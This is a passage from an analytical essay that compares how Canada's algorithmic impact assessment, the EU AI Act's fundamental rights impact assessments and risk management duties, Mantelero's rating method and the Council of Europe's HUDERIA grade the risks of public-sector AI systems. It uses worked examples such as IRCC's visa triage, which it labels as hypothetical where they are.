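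No score requires a department to abandon a system. A department could deploy even a system with the maximum score if two experts had reviewed it, a human made the final decisions and the Treasury Board approved. The Board's ministers might refuse, but the questionnaire gives them no test for whether the residual risk is acceptable. It records the expected benefits, but the score does not weigh them against the risks. IAMA is stricter in this respect because a team using it may be told to stop.

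The 2024 draft came a little closer to requiring such a judgment. Before a system goes into use, the responsible official would have to approve a summary of how its use is "fair, effective, transparent" and send it to the secretariat. The official would then have to endorse a conclusion, but the summary could still omit why the benefits justify the remaining harm.

The levels are useful in practice because a department knows early what it will have to do, and the public can check whether it has done it. The duties also increase with the stakes, so a minor clerical tool does not need approval from ministers. But people may misread "moderate impact" as a finding that the system is safe enough to use, when the level only describes how much care the system calls for.

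### One point of mitigation

Suppose a department's system scores 98 of the 169 risk points, or 58%, and the department earns 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79%. The mitigation score is just short of the threshold, so the department deducts nothing and the system is at level III.

The department then improves its audit trail and earns one more point. With 62 points it has passed 80%, so it deducts 15% from the raw score. The result is 58% × 0.85 = 49.3%, and the system is now at level II.

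Under the duties in the draft, this one point removes the requirement that a human make the final decision and moves approval from the deputy head to an assistant deputy minister. A better audit trail helps people find out afterwards why a decision was wrong, but it does not enable anyone to stop it beforehand.

A less risky system can have stricter duties than a riskier one. A system with a raw score of 52% and 79% of the mitigation points stays at level III, while a system with a raw score of 58% and one more mitigation point is at level II.

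The deduction's effect also depends on the raw score. It lowers the level only for scores of roughly 26% to 29%, 51% to 58% and 76% to 88%. A system with a raw score of 60% would remain at level III even with full marks for mitigation, because 60 × 0.85 is 51%.

There is a good argument for giving some credit for mitigation, because safeguards that work reduce the residual risk and departments might put less effort into them if they didn't affect the result. The government could make the credit less abrupt by letting the deduction grow with the mitigation score. If it rose steadily to 15% at the 80% mark, the system in the example would get a 14.8% deduction with 61 points, and would be at level II with or without the better audit trail. The levels would still have a cutoff between them, but one mitigation point would rarely matter so much.

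Lowering the level before anyone knows whether the measures work is harder to defend, because many of them are only plans at the design stage. The second assessment can show that a department has dropped a measure, but it also takes place before the system is in use. It can therefore confirm that an appeal process exists, but not that anyone manages to use it. Departments also earn some points for things the directive requires of every system, such as a way to challenge decisions, although the secretariat states that carrying out the duties attached to a level does not lower that level.

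Two published results suggest the thresholds may not matter much in practice. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points for a model for managing employment insurance work, which put the model at level I. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes a level II system for sorting work permit applications from people already in Canada, with 52 risk points and 35 mitigation points.

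These systems have raw scores of 18% and 31% under the current maximum scores, which have changed over the years. Neither is close to the next level, and neither department came near the 62 mitigation points needed for a deduction. With the deduction, the work permit system would score 26% and stay at level II, so its department had nothing to gain from the extra points. Two results are too few to show how departments usually behave, but neither shows signs of manipulation.

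### Sorting visitor visa applications

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, uses a similar system for people who apply from abroad to visit Canada. It published the assessment on 21 January 2022, according to the Open Government Portal, and announced three days later that it was extending the system to all such applications.

The system is meant to help process a growing number of applications faster. According to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*, the 2018 pilot aimed to improve client service and process applications more efficiently while continuing to protect Canadians' safety and security. IRCC (2022) reported that officers could assess routine files 87% faster with the system. This figure supports the efficiency claim, but it does not show whether the system sorts people correctly or what happens to applicants whose files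 are not routine.

The law firm Bellissimo Law Group explains in a brief to the House of Commons that rules written by experienced officers first pick out complex cases, which go straight to an officer. A model then sorts the remaining applications into low, medium and high complexity. The system can determine by itself that an applicant is eligible if the application is routine. Routine applications include some from people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. An officer must still check whether the applicant is admissible, and makes the final decision. IRCC states that the system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal.

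The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies to systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so a department cannot avoid it by leaving the final decision to a person.

Applicants are the most directly affected. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note*, the models initially covered China and India, and a third model for all other countries followed in January 2022. A decision can also affect others, such as a daughter in Toronto who wants her parents at her wedding or a company waiting for a customer to visit. The Canadian tool mostly refers to "clients", a term that could lead a department to overlook them.

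IRCC's assurance that the system never refuses anyone addresses only one kind of harm. Applicants with routine files are processed faster, and others may wait longer by comparison. An officer who receives a file marked as complex may also look harder for reasons to refuse it. And if officers were once too ready to refuse people from a certain country, fewer people there will have the earlier approval that helps make a new application routine. Those past refusals would then continue to slow their applications, even if today's officers were perfectly fair. Bellissimo Law Group quotes Andrew Griffith, a former director general at the immigration department, who described the challenge as avoiding embedding biases and creating "extra barriers for applicants".

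IRCC's assessment put the system at level II. That seems reasonable for many refusals, because the applicant can apply again and may still be able to travel. It fits less well when someone needs the visa to attend a funeral. The questionnaire assigns one level to the whole system, so the result can understate severe harm to a few applicants when most refusals cause only minor harm.

IRCC said its safeguards included privacy and security measures in the system's design, an extensive review for possible discrimination, and officers' power to overturn a finding that an applicant is eligible. Its announcement gave no results from the discrimination review, so readers cannot judge from it whether the visa models treat people equally. Amsterdam, by contrast, published figures showing which groups Smart Check wrongly flagged.

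The power to overturn an eligibility finding protects Canada from approving people too readily, but it does little for an applicant whom the system should have marked as routine. IRCC's rule that only an officer can refuse a visa protects that applicant more. This rule goes further than the directive, which does not require a human to make the final decision at level II.

How much protection the officer provides is in dispute. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* (2026) quotes the lawyer Yameena Ansari as saying that applicants are rarely told how their file moved through the system and have no formal way to challenge how it was sorted. Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, cited internal figures suggesting that officers' reviews take less than two minutes. She had seen risk indicators mentioned in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases.

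IRCC describes the system publicly, for example on its web page *Uses of technology across the department*, but applicants cannot learn from a general description what happened to their own files. Under the 2024 draft, a department that denies someone a service would tell them the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used that output. If IRCC applied this to sorting, it would address much of the lawyers' complaint about explanations, but not the complaint that applicants cannot challenge the sorting itself.

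The peer review is the weakest part of the published record. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, carried it out in 2018. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover all the considerations in the directive, which came later. The review also predates the third model, the one for the rest of the world, by more than three years, so it could have found problems in the general approach but could not have tested that model.

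### Missing and late assessments

The visa system had already helped process more than a million applications by the time IRCC published its assessment. The department may not have broken any rule, since the directive applied to systems developed or acquired after 1 April 2020. But those applicants did not have the protection of a published assessment, and IRCC had relied on the system for several years before making its case for extending it.

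In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, secretariat staff Bitar, Hall and Deshaies examined the timing of publication as one of several challenges, along with the directive's scope, its treatment of affected clients, and peer review. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the April 2023 changes required departments to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before using a system, and extended the rules to internal services.

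After the 2023 amendments, departments had a year to bring existing systems into line with several of the new duties, and six months for new systems. *SCITUS* (2026), which proposes a framework for complying with Canadian AI rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the more recent deadline for existing systems, a year after the latest amendments. These delays are understandable when a department has to rebuild a system in use, but they mean that people already subject to the system wait longest for the new protections.

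It is difficult to tell how many systems lack an assessment they should have. IRCC had published seven assessments by December 2023, according to its reply to a parliamentary question, *Q-1772* (2023). The government has also published an early version of a register of its AI systems, which officials compiled from impact assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other records. A system in the register without an assessment may not need one, because the register can include AI that makes no decisions about clients.

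Open Government Partnership's *Public Webinars* reports that in February 2026 the Treasury Board was revising the tool to make it easier to use, adapt it to generative AI and give departments more flexibility with low-impact systems "in order to encourage compliance". That aim is a more direct hint that some departments were not complying. An easier form might lead departments to assess more systems, but it could also make it easier to describe a risky system as low-impact.

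### Checking the answers

Each department scores its own system, and the score determines how much scrutiny the system faces. Departments therefore have a reason to be optimistic about the risks and safeguards. The secretariat asks them to be ready to provide documentary evidence on request, which is a weaker check than reviewing every assessment.

The government has tried to improve the quality of the answers. When it updated the tool in 2025, it added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, and more space for explanations. It had also published guidance that January to make peer reviews more consistent. Under the 2023 directive, experts reviewed the system itself. The 2024 draft would also have them review the impact assessment and supporting documents, so that someone outside the project could question an implausible answer.

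This would not help at level I, which has no peer review. A department that wrongly scores a system at 25% instead of 26% avoids the expert who might have noticed the mistake. The secretariat could send a random sample of level I assessments to reviewers, much as Amsterdam planned random checks to test its staff's judgment.

The form of the assessment can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. IRCC's work permit assessment lists the respondent as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" and the job title as "N/A". The current questionnaire has a field for the name of the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, a small change that gives journalists and members of parliament someone to question.

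Scores from different years are difficult to compare. The secretariat's staff call the tool a work in progress, and World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes how they have changed its questions and scoring since it began. A system could therefore move to a different level even if what it does stays the same. The move may be justified if the new questions identify a risk the old ones missed, but a change in score is poor evidence that a department has become more or less careful.

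Jonathan Macdonald, who directs responsible AI at the secretariat, said at the 2026 webinar that a one-time assessment was not enough, because systems change. Under the 2024 draft, departments would also record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff override the system, and use these records to correct problems. For the visa system, such records could show how often officers override it, but a low number could mean either that the system is accurate or that officers have too little time to question it.

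### Who counts as consulted

Consultations are worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67, or 87%, and receive the full deduction. The questions cover whom the department consulted, at what stage, what concerns came up and how it will address them. But the secretariat's guidance on whom to consult lists federal colleagues as well as clients and groups that represent them, so a department could consult widely without speaking to anyone who will be subject to the system.

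For the third review of the directive, the government consulted more than 30 stakeholder groups, including universities, civil society organisations, unions and the Canadian Human Rights Commission. These groups could point out general problems, but they were less likely to know, for instance, what it is like to apply for a visa from a country where few people have travelled to Canada before.

Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned at the webinar that an organisation can write an assessment that obscures harm and so helps to legitimise a harmful system. She wanted assessments to leave room for rejecting the system. Canadian departments are free to do this, but nothing in the scoring leads them to it. If affected people object to the whole idea of a system, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did, the department can record their concern, explain how it will respond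 and earn points for consulting them.

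## Assessing effects on rights in Europe

Canada's questionnaire adds up a system's effects on rights, health and income, so a low risk to one can offset a high risk to another. In Europe, some assessors rate the risk to each right separately and never combine the results. Others have tried to express each risk as a number.

From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they start using a high-risk AI system. The rights are those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include privacy, non-discrimination, education and a fair trial. The requirement was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed it.

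### Who has to carry out a FRIA

An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in areas such as education, recruitment, welfare, policing and migration. A provider can argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, in which case the high-risk rules do not apply. This exception does not cover systems that profile people.

Article 27 applies to only some of the organisations that use these systems. The text of the law, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, requires public bodies and private providers of public services to carry out a FRIA for every use on the list except critical infrastructure. Other organisations need one only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

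Amsterdam would have needed a FRIA for Smart Check, because the list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. A supermarket chain that screens job applicants with AI would not need one, although recruitment is also on the list. The distinction has some basis, since a job applicant can try another supermarket, while a resident of Amsterdam cannot choose another welfare office. But if most supermarkets buy the same screening tool, an applicant it wrongly rejects may have no real alternative either.

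### What a FRIA must contain

The deployer has to describe six things:

- the process in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose
- how long and how often it will use the system
- which categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect in that setting
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
- how staff will oversee the system
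- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaints procedure

These requirements cover purpose and affected people fairly well. A school district would have to explain how it uses the software's score in its decisions, as well as state that it wants to reduce dropout. It would also have to consider pupils, in addition to the counsellors who use the software.

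The list is much weaker on acceptable risk. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but Article 27 does not require this of deployers. They do not have to show that the system has any benefit, compare it with an alternative or conclude that using it is reasonable. An organisation could describe all six things fully and honestly and still deploy a system that does more harm than good, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, might stop it.

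The last item on the list covers what happens after harm has occurred. A complaints procedure is little help to a family that has already fallen into debt because a city wrongly stopped its benefits. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) interprets the last two items more broadly, as requiring measures to prevent or reduce harm. This interpretation is more useful, but a deployer in a hurry could follow the narrower wording.

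### Notification and data protection

After finishing the FRIA, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and submits a completed template. Some systems that an authority has allowed into use for exceptional reasons, such as public security, are exempt. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database.

Article 27 requires deployers to notify the authority, but not to get its permission. Data protection law requires consulting the authority first when the risk remains high. Article 27 has no equivalent rule, so a deployer that reports a severe risk does not have to wait for a reply.

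The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. For example, a town could save work by relying on the FRIA of a neighbouring town that uses the same software in the same way. This is risky if the second town has many more recent migrants, because errors that were rare in the first town may be common there. The deployer itself judges whether something has changed and, if so, must update the information.

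Many deployers will already have carried out a data protection impact assessment. The AI Act originally stated that the FRIA would "complement" that assessment. An amended version lets deployers refer to the relevant parts of it or copy them into the FRIA. *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network for data protection officers, combines the two assessments in one document. The blank template is 64 pages long, so it is understandable that deployers would want to avoid repetition.

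But copying works only if the first assessment was good. In principle, data protection assessments already cover risks to all of people's rights, but Mantelero and colleagues write that organisations often assess these risks badly. A welfare department might record that it has a legal basis for using applicants' housing data and deletes the data on time, without asking whether using the data leads it to investigate migrants more often. If it copied that text into a FRIA, the FRIA would have the same omission.

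### The draft template

The European Commission published a draft of the template on 16 November 2026. Its AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template consists of questions that follow the order of Article 27, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool.

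The accompanying draft explanatory notice gives guidance on which deployers need to do a FRIA, when they should do it, and how their duty relates to the provider's. The relationship between the two duties matters because deployers depend on providers for much of what they know about a system, including its error rates.

Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to try the template on one of their own systems and gave them until 4 December 2026 to express interest. These trials should show whether deployers such as town halls and banks can understand the questions. They are less suited to checking the answers, because a deployer that has overlooked a group of people may still find the template easy to complete.

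The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) recommended that the Commission consult the public on the template, and the Commission is now doing so. ENNHRI also recommended that the people who carry out a FRIA have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does, and that the benchmarks come from human rights standards. It wanted the Commission to emphasise that the main purpose of a FRIA is to prevent violations.

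Even with a good template, the deployer still judges its own project. Mantelero and colleagues suggest that data protection authorities could step in under data protection law if deployers neglect their FRIAs or the responsible authorities fail to enforce the duty. This check would be available whenever a system uses personal data, as most systems that affect individuals do.

### Mantelero's method

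Article 27 requires deployers to identify risks but gives no scale for rating them. Alessandro Mantelero, a professor at the Politecnico di Torino, has developed one. He led the working group behind the 2025 Catalan model and prepared a guidance note for the European Commission's research department, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026). The note, dated May 2026, is meant for researchers who apply for EU funding and the experts who review the ethics of their projects. It carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance.

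The note may still influence what researchers do. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the reviewers' checklist includes asking for a FRIA if a proposal lacks one. Rijo also points out that the websites cited in the note were last accessed in early 2024 and that the note does not mention the AI Act's new dates. Deployers should therefore look elsewhere for their deadlines, but the rating method does not depend on those dates.

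The method has three phases. In the first, a team describes the system and its setting, and identifies the people and rights it might affect. Mantelero and colleagues distinguish risks that come from the AI itself, from the technology around it and from the place where people use it. Training data that under-represent a group are an example of the first kind of risk. Poor scanner images are an example of the second, because they can make a sound cancer-detection model fail. As an example of the third, the same video surveillance might be proportionate in an area with a lot of crime but unjustified in a quiet one.

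The team has to consider many rights besides privacy. For example, Mantelero notes that companion robots for schoolchildren could affect the right to education, the rights of the child and freedom of thought and religion, because a robot may convey values as it talks. If the system clearly threatens nobody's rights, the team can end the assessment here.

In the second phase, the team rates four things for each right that is at risk:

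| Factor | What the team judges | Contributes to |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the harm is | Likelihood |
| Exposure | How much of the affected population it could reach | Likelihood |
| Gravity | How bad it would be for those people | Severity |
| Effort | How hard it would be to overcome or reverse | Severity |

Each rating is low, medium, high or very high. The team combines probability and exposure into a rating for likelihood, and gravity and effort into a rating for severity. It then combines likelihood and severity into a level of risk for that right. No stage uses numbers, which makes sense because the labels only put risks in order. Nobody has measured whether the step from "medium" to "high" is as large as the step from "high" to "very high", so adding or multiplying the labels as numbers would make the result look more precise than the judgments behind it.

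The team does not average the results across rights. Mantelero and colleagues give the example of a system with a small impact on data protection and a large impact on freedom of expression. Its overall impact is not "medium", because better data protection does nothing for a person whose speech the system suppresses.

In the third phase, the team chooses measures to prevent or reduce each risk, puts them into practice and monitors whether they work. It rates the risks again to see what remains, and returns to the first phase if the technology or the setting changes.

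### The method in a school district

The Catalan Data Protection Authority, APDCAT, presented the model to the Parliament of Catalonia in January 2025, along with four real cases in education, personnel management, cancer imaging and social welfare. The education case included predicting which students might drop out, a task much like choosing pupils for tutoring in the imaginary district. That district's figures, together with invented ratings, can show how the method works.

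The district first states that it will use the score once a year to choose pupils for tutoring. The team decides that three rights need a closer look.

| Right | Possible harm | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | A pupil who needs tutoring does not get it | High | High |
| Non-discrimination | The model ranks pupils from one ethnic group too low for help | Medium | High |
| Data protection | Staff look up scores that they do not need | Medium | Medium |

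The rating for education is based on the district's test, in which the model missed more than half of the pupils who did not graduate on time (110 of 200). The team therefore rates both probability and exposure as high. It rates gravity as high because these pupils may leave school without a diploma, and effort as high because this is hard to correct years later.

If the team measured exposure among all 2,000 pupils who enter high school, the 110 would be 5.5% of the population and exposure would instead be low. The smaller population is the better choice because a pupil who would never have needed a tutor cannot suffer this harm.

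The district then adds 50 places for pupils referred by teachers, which reduces the number missed from 110 to 80, or 40% of those who need help. The team lowers the likelihood from high to medium. The severity stays high because the extra places do not help the 80 pupils who are still missed. To protect pupils' data, the district lets only counsellors see the scores and deletes them each summer, and both data protection ratings fall to low.

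Better data protection would have lowered a Canadian-style total even if the district had added no places. Mantelero's method still shows the remaining risk to education. For non-discrimination, the district would have to check each year whether the model misses more pupils from some ethnic groups than others, and the rating should not fall until the district has the results.

But these ratings don't show how many pupils the district would miss if it gave the same places to its weakest schools without using scores. That comparison matters most for the decision, and the team has to make it separately.

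### How far the ratings depend on the expert

Mantelero and colleagues believe that only experts can carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), because it requires knowledge of fundamental rights, of AI and of the society in which the system will operate. They provide a questionnaire for the first phase, but think no questionnaire can cover every use of AI.

This avoids a weakness of Canada's tool, where the questions are the same for a visa system and a payroll system. It also makes the result less predictable. In an interview that APDCAT published, Mantelero said the final result would always depend on the skill and judgment of the expert applying the model. Two careful experts could disagree about whether the harm to the district's pupils is "high" or "very high", and the method includes no way to settle the disagreement.

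The four Catalan cases are useful evidence that organisations can carry out the assessment, but weaker evidence that it gives the right answer. Staff of organisations that use AI, including the bank CaixaBank, helped develop the model. Mantelero singled out the CaixaBank case because its results were "quite positive". To find out how reliable the ratings are, someone would have to give the same system to several teams and compare their assessments.

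In October 2026, APDCAT released a free computer program to make the method easier to use. It takes an organisation through the assessment in six steps, from a description of the system to the remaining risk for each right. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, quotes the authority's warning that the results "depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization". The program can ensure that a team rates all four factors, but the team will still leave out any group of people it doesn't know about.

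In the newspaper Ara's *The Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights*, the authority's director, Meritxell Borràs, says that if an assessment finds a significant risk, "a mechanism must be found to mitigate it", with the aim of eliminating or minimising the risk. Her remark does not cover what should happen when no mechanism is good enough. An assessment that treats every risk as a problem to mitigate would encourage other cities to spend months on fixes, as Amsterdam's team did when it reweighted Smart Check's training data.

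### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has its own method, called HUDERIA. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the method in November 2024. HUDERIA assesses how AI systems could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it also covers harms that no single person suffers, such as damage to the fairness of an election. It is non-binding guidance that supports the Council's treaty on AI.

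HUDERIA has four parts: context analysis, stakeholder engagement, risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. A hypothetical region of 1.2 million people could use it to assess an AI system that ranks emergency calls by urgency.

The region would begin with the context, collecting information about the system's design and about the emergency service, such as how many calls go unanswered at busy times and what happens when the system is wrong. It would also consider whether AI suits the problem at all. If callers wait because there are too few ambulances, a better ranking will not help much.

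The team next engages with stakeholders, before it settles on a list of harms. The region might talk to call handlers, paramedics, patients and disability groups. Suppose it learns that 400 residents have a severe speech disorder and that some of them worry about the system's speech recognition. Tests then show that the system sometimes gives their urgent calls a low priority, so someone having a stroke could die while waiting for an ambulance.

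The team also finds a less serious problem. The software company copies the records of all 1.2 million residents into its own database to locate callers, including some details it does not need. In the third part of HUDERIA, the team assesses both harms. In the fourth, it plans how to avoid or reduce them and how people can obtain a remedy. The region might send every call the system has trouble understanding straight to a human. It would then repeat the assessment as the system or its use changed.

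### The 2022 index

An early proposal for HUDERIA would have given each of these harms a score. David Leslie and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, set it out in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI Systems* (2022). The assessor would have calculated severity by adding 1 to 4 points for the gravity of the harm and 0.5 to 2 points for the number of people affected. Adding another 1 to 4 points for likelihood gave the "risk index number".

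The emergency service's two harms would score as follows, if the team considered the first possible and the second almost certain:

| Harm | Gravity | People affected | Likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caller with a speech disorder dies waiting for an ambulance | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| The company holds unnecessary details about residents | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The surplus data would outrank the possible deaths. The proposal scored the number of people affected on a range half as wide as the range for gravity, which limits this effect but does not prevent it. The index also gives only a total, so an official who saw 6.5 and 7 would think the two harms were similar and might deal with the database first.

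A defender of the index could rightly reply that the region should address both problems, and that the likelihood in the first row may be too low. If the team rated the deaths as very likely, the total would rise to 8.5. But likelihood is hardest to estimate for small groups. If 40 of the 400 people call in a year and a tenth of those calls are urgent, the region has only four urgent calls from which to estimate how often the system gets them wrong, and it could see no errors that year.

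The adopted version of HUDERIA keeps the factors in the index, but the team has to weigh them without a formula. It considers how grave and how probable a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. The adopted version also keeps the context analysis and stakeholder engagement from the 2022 proposal. Both matter more to the 400 residents than the arithmetic does, because the region has to discover a harm before it can score it.

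### What counting people can hide

Mantelero's method would assess the two harms in the example separately. The deaths concern the right to life and non-discrimination, and the database concerns data protection. A low risk rating for the database would not change the region's rating for the right to life, no matter how many people's details the database contained.

The number of people can still affect that rating through exposure. Exposure is low if the region counts all its residents as the affected population, because the 400 are only one in 3,000 of them. If it counts only people with severe speech disorders, nearly all of them are exposed and the rating is very high, although the system is equally dangerous to them in both cases.

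The second choice is better, and the wording of Article 27 supports it, since the deployer must name the groups that the system is likely to affect in its specific setting. But an emergency service could easily write "callers" and think it had complied. Article 27 does not require the service to talk to disability groups, who might have pointed out the mistake. HUDERIA is voluntary, but its engagement with stakeholders makes it more likely that someone will point out such a mistake.

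The number of people affected still matters. An error that puts 40,000 people at risk of death is worse than one that puts 400 at the same risk, and a region that can fix only one this year should start with the larger. The safest course is to report the gravity for each person and the number of people side by side, so that whoever decides can see both.

Keeping the risks to each right separate also has a drawback. Mantelero's method might leave an official with a high risk to privacy, a high risk to education and enough money to reduce only one. An index would at least give an answer. Without one, the official would have to choose and explain why, which takes longer but lets other people see and challenge the reasons.

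### Whether interference with a right can be graded

Some lawyers object to all of these scales because, in their view, a right is either respected or violated. If a court convicts someone without letting them see the evidence, it has denied them a fair trial, and it would be odd to call this a "medium" violation. They also fear that grading will make violations seem tolerable, and that a company might take a "low" rating for the right to privacy as permission to violate it.

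In *Assessing the (Severity of) Impacts on Fundamental Rights* (2025), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos defend grading impacts by severity and propose criteria for doing so. Their position is easier to understand if we separate interference from violation. The state interferes with the right to privacy whenever it searches a home or reads a letter, but it violates that right only if the interference is unjustified. Whether a violation has occurred may be a yes-or-no question, but an interference can be more or less severe. Reading the address on one envelope is a smaller intrusion than reading all of someone's letters for a year.

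European courts already distinguish serious interferences with rights from lesser ones. In the Ministerio Fiscal case of 2018, Spanish police were investigating the theft of a mobile phone and wanted to know who owned the SIM cards used in it since the theft. The EU's Court of Justice held that identifying the owners was not a serious interference with privacy, because the names alone would reveal little about their private lives. The need to investigate ordinary crime could therefore justify it, whereas only the fight against serious crime could have justified a serious interference.

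The court's ruling counters the claim that grading has no place in the law of rights, but the court used the grade differently from many risk assessors. It decided how serious the interference was in order to decide how strong the justification had to be. The second version of the Dutch IAMA works in much the same way, grading interferences as serious, medium or light. An assessor who rates an interference as "low" therefore still has to assess whether it is justified.

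The second half of the assessment, whether the interference is justified, can change the result. A school that posts pupils' lunch orders on its website interferes only slightly with their privacy, but it still violates their right if it has no reason to do so. Interference with a few rights can never be justified. The ban on torture and inhuman treatment has no exceptions, so a police force cannot defend an interrogation system on the grounds that it will rarely lead to such treatment or that it solves many crimes.

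The fear that people will misread "low" as permission is harder to answer, because it depends on how organisations behave. Criteria like those of Malgieri and Santos can make a rating less arbitrary and give critics something specific to dispute, but they cannot force a deployer to ask whether the interference is necessary. Article 27 does not require that question, so a deployer could rate the school's website correctly in a FRIA without noting that there was no need to post the lunch orders.

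## When the EU AI Act treats a remaining risk as acceptable

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of every high-risk system, not the deployer, to decide whether the remaining risks to health, safety and fundamental rights are acceptable.

### What Article 9 requires

The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, and adopts measures to reduce them. It has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, and later take into account what it learns from the system's use.

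The Act requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as is "technically feasible". The provider must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A company whose software ranks college applicants might remove an input that reveals disability, have a person review borderline rejections, and warn colleges which courses it has not tested the ranking on. The warning alone would not be enough if a better design could have removed the problem.

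After these measures, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system must be "judged to be acceptable". *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023), which analysed the 2021 draft, describes a loop in which the provider adds more measures and judges the risk again if it is still unacceptable. If no measure is enough, the provider must stop developing and deploying the system, a rule that Canada's directive does not have.

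The Act requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who makes that judgment. Schuett reads Article 16 as leaving it to providers, because that article makes them responsible for meeting the requirements. For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider also certifies its own compliance.

The Act does not define "acceptable" either. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but gives no way to combine them. Schuett borrows a definition from international safety guidance, in which the acceptable level depends on "the current values of society". He thinks providers must weigh risks against benefits and cannot simply rely on their own risk appetite. But the Act sets no threshold for this weighing, so he concludes that "providers are left to their own devices".

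The duty is less clear because Article 9 covers only risks that the provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information. This limit is probably meant to spare providers from answering for things outside their control, but read literally, it would also exclude a grave risk that nobody knows how to reduce. It would make little sense to judge the small risks and skip that one, and the duty to judge the overall residual risk suggests that providers may not skip it.

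### The new dates and the unfinished standard

The EU postponed this duty along with the one in Article 27. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start to the availability of technical standards and other support, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The amendment that followed, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

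Providers need the standards because the Act gives so little detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, the standard is "harmonised", and authorities presume that a provider that follows it complies with the matching part of the Act.

The standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, is still a draft. It dates from May 2026 and comes from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). The Finnish standards body, SFS (2026), took comments on it from May to July, and the German comment period ran until 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

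The draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but it specifies no acceptable levels, so providers have to set their own. This is understandable, since the standard has to cover both water pumps and college admissions, and no single level would suit both. An annex deals with setting criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, but it is only informative, so a provider can comply with the standard without following it.

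The draft could also take a long time to finalise. A companion standard on quality management failed its first vote after national members sent 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). A formal vote on it ended only in June 2026, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists it as not harmonised.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the formal vote on AI standards that do well in the comment round. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would deal with the comments in the next version. If the risk management standard takes this route, a good objection to how it treats acceptable risk may come too late to change the first edition.

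### Four tests for one safeguard

Lawyers and engineers have several established ways to decide how much safety is enough. They can give different answers to the same question.

Suppose a company sells an AI system that controls the pressure in a city's water mains. Over its life, the system has a 4% chance of bursting a main and causing €5 million of flood damage. An independent shut-off valve would cost €200,000 and lower that chance to 1%, reducing the expected damage by €150,000 (3% of €5 million).

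The Hand formula comes from American negligence law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the court had to decide whether it was negligent to leave a barge unattended after it broke loose and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required when its burden is less than the probability of the harm times the loss, or B < P × L. The valve costs €200,000 and prevents an expected loss of €150,000, so the formula does not require it.

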